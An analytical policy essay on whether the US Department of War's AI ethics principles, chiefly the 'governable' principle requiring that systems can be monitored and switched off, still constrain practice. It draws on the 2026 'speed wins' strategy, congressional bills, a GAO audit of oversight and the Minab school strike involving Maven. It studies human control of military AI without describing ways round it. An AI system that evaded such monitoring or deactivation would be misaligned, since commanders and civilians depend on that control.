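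Britain has no "governable" principle. Its policy starts from human control and holds people accountable for a system's "outcomes", the word the Department deleted from its "responsible" principle. This gives a British inquiry a firmer basis for asking who is responsible for a bad result, but leaves engineers with less guidance on what they must build.

The Political Declaration is the weakest of the three on this point. It advises states to adopt "appropriate safeguards" and gives the two halves of the American principle as examples, so a state could choose different safeguards and still follow the declaration.

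More than 50 states had endorsed the Political Declaration by the end of 2024, but American support for such texts has since weakened. The United States did not sign the joint declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, although it had backed the equivalent document in Seoul in 2024. That decision did not withdraw US support for the Political Declaration, but neither the President's June 2026 memorandum nor the Department's January strategy mentions the Declaration.

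### The January 2026 strategy

Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the priorities on 9 January 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It set out to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force, on the reasoning that "speed wins". Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy's seven lead projects include AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. That leaves little time to test whether people can stop each new model, and fresh tests are needed because results from the previous version may not carry over.

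A monthly Barrier Removal Board can now waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Neither the five principles nor Directive 3000.09 comes from a statute. But under the directive, only the Deputy Secretary can waive its senior review, and the strategy doesn't specify which procedure would prevail.

The "blockers" that Hegseth's text lists for removal include data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation, but not Responsible AI, although Defense One (2026) counted it among them. The inclusion of testing may matter more for governability, because the Department learns mainly through tests whether a system detects its own faults and stops when it should.

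Hegseth dealt with Responsible AI under a separate heading, promising "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. The developer Anthropic refused such terms, which led to a public dispute. Hegseth used the term Responsible AI, which since 2021 had meant the programme for applying the five principles, to cover the content of a model's answers and the limits that its supplier could set.

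The new meaning does not contradict governability, because a model can come without any restrictions from its supplier and still have an off switch that its operator controls. But the strategy's account of Responsible AI does not mention detecting unintended behaviour or stopping a system. Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy, which gives the office grounds to rewrite the Pathway and the toolkit.

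### Whether the principles are still in force

Hegseth's strategy does not mention or rescind the 2020 principles, and the 2023 directive still required weapons to comply with them. Judging by these texts, the principles remained Department policy in the summer of 2026. They were less secure than before, because the Secretary had ordered the alignment of AI policy and the President had ordered the directive to be rewritten.

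The White House memorandum also introduced competing terms. It requires AI across the national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This overlaps with governability but is looser, since an agency could correct a system by retraining it without ever building a way to switch it off. The memorandum is stricter than the principle about who may stop a system, because it bars companies from keeping the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on. This rules out a supplier's remote cut-off, which would have been one way to meet the 2020 principle. The memorandum also directs the Department to bring all its relevant policies into line.

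So far, Congress has enacted reporting requirements but not the principles themselves. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces these requirements through successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy. The Department can still weaken its own rules, but it must brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and give written notice of any waiver within 30 days. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

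The act for 2026 comes closer to the principles. It requires a framework for assessing the Department's AI models by June 2027, which must cover, among other things, "compliance with ethical principles". Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no substantive performance thresholds. Assessments are also compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, which could leave out a powerful targeting tool used by a small staff.

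The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a Senate bill, would go much further by writing versions of all five principles into title 10 of the United States Code, which governs the armed forces. Its second principle is about accuracy instead of bias. Its fifth requires that human operators keep the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and have "a means for human intervention" to disengage or deactivate a system whose behaviour is unintended or illegal. An automatic cut-off alone would no longer be enough. Danny Hillis asked the Defense Innovation Board for a similar requirement in 2019.

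The bill limits this with exceptions for mines, unarmed platforms, many defensive weapons and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The Secretary could also exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, but only after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and only if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. A homing missile with an AI seeker and no recall link would probably need that exemption.

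In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this text into its draft of the 2027 defence act, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Its draft calls for methods of intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and a central record of failures and near misses. The House committee's draft is less detailed and would give the Department a year to update its own policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's existing waiver,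 so it is unclear whether the Department could still use that waiver.

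## Do the principles constrain what the Department does?

Until Congress writes the principles into law, the Department polices its own compliance with them. In *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, an essay for the national security website War on the Rocks, Jorrit Kamminga (2022) expected little from such self-regulation while armed forces compete over AI. Kamminga directs the ethics division of a research firm that specialises in AI and defence.

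### A bicycle brake on a missile

Kamminga's first premise is that governments have been adopting principles "without enforcement or compliance authorities", so nobody has the job of stopping a programme that ignores them. The second is that military competition rewards speed. Kamminga cited the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another body that Eric Schmidt chaired. The report's main message was that the United States must not let China gain a decisive lead in AI, and getting ethical checks in order first was not its core recommendation.

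If both premises hold, an official gains by fielding a system quickly and loses nothing by skipping an ethical review. Kamminga concluded that as long as countries consider only the need to compete, ethics will be like "the bicycle brakes on a hypersonic missile", an image adapted from the sociologist Ulrich Beck. The argument needs both premises, because officials in a hurry would still have to comply if somebody enforced the principles, and many might comply without enforcement if they weren't in a hurry.

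Kamminga's description of enforcement was accurate in September 2022 but is now partly out of date for weapons. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior officials review certain autonomous weapons and can hold them back if their AI does not meet the principles. The description still holds for most of the Department's AI, which this review does not cover.

The CDAO, which leads the Department's AI policy, has also struggled with work more basic than enforcement. In November 2024 the Department's inspector general found that it was late in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the Department's AI adoption strategy. Other parts of the Department therefore lacked a clear account of its responsibilities, and the CDAO and the chief information officer's staff were confused about their respective roles.

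In August 2025 the Department moved the CDAO down a level, so that it reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts warned this could sideline the Department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told the outlet that the move had instead let the office work much more quickly and concentrate on delivering AI. He may well be right about delivery, but delivering AI faster does not necessarily give the office more power to refuse it. The Board had wanted the committee that checked AI projects against the principles to report to the Deputy Secretary.

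### Whether safeguards slow the military down

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, with its slogan that "speed wins", is strong evidence for Kamminga's second premise. In June 2022, the British government had similarly promised an approach to military AI that would "enable – rather than constrain" its adoption. Kamminga thought such statements immediately weakened any ethical commitment that came with them.

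Officials who defend the principles reply that safeguards speed adoption, because soldiers hesitate to use software they don't trust, and testing and monitoring overcome that hesitancy. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces this reasoning to the Pathway. CDAO officials told the auditors that their Responsible AI Division was meant to speed adoption in this way and to streamline policy barriers. GAO takes a similar view, writing that the Department must develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently".

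The reply works well for some safeguards. A pilot will be reluctant to fly beside an armed drone that might malfunction and can't be stopped, so an off switch makes the drone more useful to its own side. The military case for governability is therefore stronger than Kamminga's argument implies. But the reply is weaker when the users of a system are not the people it puts at risk. If a targeting tool is fast but misidentifies one building in 200, its operators may still trust it and adopt it eagerly, because its errors harm the people in the buildings. A programme that justifies its safeguards by speed also has no obvious reason to keep one that only slows things down.

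Lucy Suchman, who objected to the vagueness of "appropriate" in 2020, also told the Associated Press that she worried the principles were an "ethics-washing project", meaning a display of ethical concern that changes little. The charge is somewhat plausible because the Department wanted to win over Silicon Valley after the Google protest. But even if the Department adopted the principles to improve its image, it could still have to answer for them later.

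Kamminga also makes this counterpoint. Because the Department made its commitment in public, it arguably has to report on its progress and account for any gap between the principles and its practice. Kamminga then complains that "there have so far not been public statements related to implementation". This is wrong, because the Department had published the Pathway three months earlier and Hicks's memorandum was more than a year old. Kamminga's next sentence even cites the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines of November 2021. Kamminga could fairly have said that these documents were plans and advice, and that outsiders could not yet tell whether they had changed any programme. The Pathway did, however, give auditors a list to check.

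### What the auditors found

A Senate committee asked for the audit in a report on the 2025 defence bill, and GAO published the results on 14 October 2026. From 12 June to 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed 10 components of the Department, including the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI. CDAO officials said in February 2026 that the Department had reported 378 uses in all. They thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, which is also the source for the survey dates and most of the answers below.

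| Subject of the question | Answers from the 10 components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said their system had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | 9 had them or had begun to set them up |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | 7 had taken steps |

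The four systems without matching requirements are a concern because, four years after Hicks made requirements one of the six tenets, their respondents could point to no requirement that reflected any tenet. These systems may still have an off switch, since an engineer may include one for ordinary safety reasons without having heard of Responsible AI. A matching requirement wouldn't prove that a system has one either, because it could concern training or data instead.

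The answers on monitoring are closer to governability, because nobody is likely to notice unintended behaviour in time to stop it unless someone watches the system's outputs after deployment. Seven components expected continuous monitoring and none ruled it out, which is more than Kamminga's argument would suggest. The other three did not know, although the question was about a system they had reported on themselves. The published answers do not show whether an operator could disengage or deactivate the system.

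According to EconoTimes, GAO warned that the sample cannot show how common these answers are across the Department. The ten cases are less than 3% of the 378. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. The survey also closed five months before Hegseth issued his strategy, so the answers cannot show what the strategy changed.

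Figures for the programme as a whole don't have this sampling problem, and they are less encouraging. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that, as of February 2026, the CDAO had filled only three of its 10 authorised Responsible AI posts. The authorised posts include one for an AI ethicist, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In April 2026, nearly four years after the Department published the Pathway, the CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Completing the other 35 is a real achievement, though one of the first that officials counted as complete was naming Responsible AI leads in each component, which is far easier than building a monitor that works.

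The working council that Hicks had set up to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials in four components ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while it built its own oversight. The council has met again since, but it still has no charter, and the auditors warned that it could stop meeting again.

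Two complaints in the survey bear on whether anyone can apply the principles to the riskiest systems. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where the military does much of its most sensitive work. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This mainly affects traceability, but it also affects governability, because people need to know what a model should do to recognise when it is doing something else. In 2022, Kamminga had hoped that the principles would make the Department strict with suppliers about transparency, but noted that explainability was still too unsettled an idea to become a legal requirement.

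The auditors recommended that the Department write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing. The Department agreed to both by email, but it has been slow to act on similar advice. GAO had earlier recommended that it set a timeline for fully defining its AI workforce. The Department partly agreed, promised in August 2024 to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026, and said it needed more money to finish. In May 2026, GAO still listed its earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and collaboration as open, and it has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry them out.

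Kamminga's counterpoint is therefore partly right. Because the Department had published its tenets and its 64 tasks, auditors could measure it against them and tell Congress where it fell short. But the auditors can only make recommendations, and officials do not lose programmes when a line of effort is late.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Department over "any lawful use" terms was about limits that an outside party could enforce. After the company refused the terms, the Department designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and on 13 October 2026 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny reported.

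The five principles cannot settle this dispute because none of them prohibits a particular use of AI. A supplier's usage policy can, and the supplier can refuse to sell to a customer who won't accept it. The Department ruled out such policies, which a company could have held it to, and kept limits that it interprets and enforces itself. That fits Kamminga's premise about enforcement.

It does not show that the Department broke its principles. An elected government answers to voters for its use of force and a private company does not, which is a serious reason not to leave decisions about lawful operations to a supplier. Commanders also have less control over a model if its maker can restrict it mid-campaign. But the Department's position makes its internal safeguards more important at a time when most posts in the office responsible for them are empty.

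### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children; other reports give slightly different numbers. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, which helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

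As of 26 November, the Department had not released its official findings. By 11 March, a US military investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States fired the missile, a Tomahawk, and that its targeting data was out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited the New York Times for this conclusion and called the use of old intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Department release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

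The public's knowledge of the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to the press. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting from 19 September, gives the fullest sequence of events. Years earlier, US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Investigators reportedly listed over-reliance on AI, faulty intelligence and outdated images among the causes. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also cites cuts to the staff who work on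 preventing civilian harm.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed.

According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the possibility that a strike on a neighbouring military facility had hit the school by accident. These findings are compatible with the press accounts, because an armed force can deliberately target a building that an old record lists as a military site, and its failure to check the record can still be unlawful.

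If the press accounts are right, Minab closely resembles the hypothetical clinic that a decision-support system listed as a barracks. The software showed no clear "unintended behavior" that would have called for disengagement, and deactivating Maven would not have stopped a Tomahawk already in flight. The relevant part of the governable principle is the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. To have that ability, Maven would have had to warn users how old the record was or compare the record with newer images. It could not have found the analysts' 2019 note without access to the system that held it.

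The traceable principle seems to apply even more directly, since it calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. Some Central Command staff apparently relied on Maven for a check that its supplier did not consider its job. The Department's case for Responsible AI offers little protection against this mistake, because it treats hesitancy as the problem to overcome, while people at Minab reportedly trusted the software too much.

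Speed may have contributed as well. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the material behind each target, which makes meaningful human control difficult. The time available depends partly on staffing. If an analyst needs an hour to check recent images of a target, 125 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so planners could presumably have checked fixed sites such as the one in Minab in advance.

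Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, gave O'Connor a simpler explanation for the missing checks. He said armed forces seldom request features that would help prevent civilian harm, so developers don't build them. This fits the reports of the four survey respondents who found nothing in their system's requirements to match the Responsible AI tenets, though there is no public evidence that Maven was among those cases. Lewis thinks it matters more whether anyone checks the results afterwards than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

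Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares every target record with recent satellite images could catch an error like the one at Minab. But if it checks only the main intelligence database, it will miss corrections analysts have recorded elsewhere.
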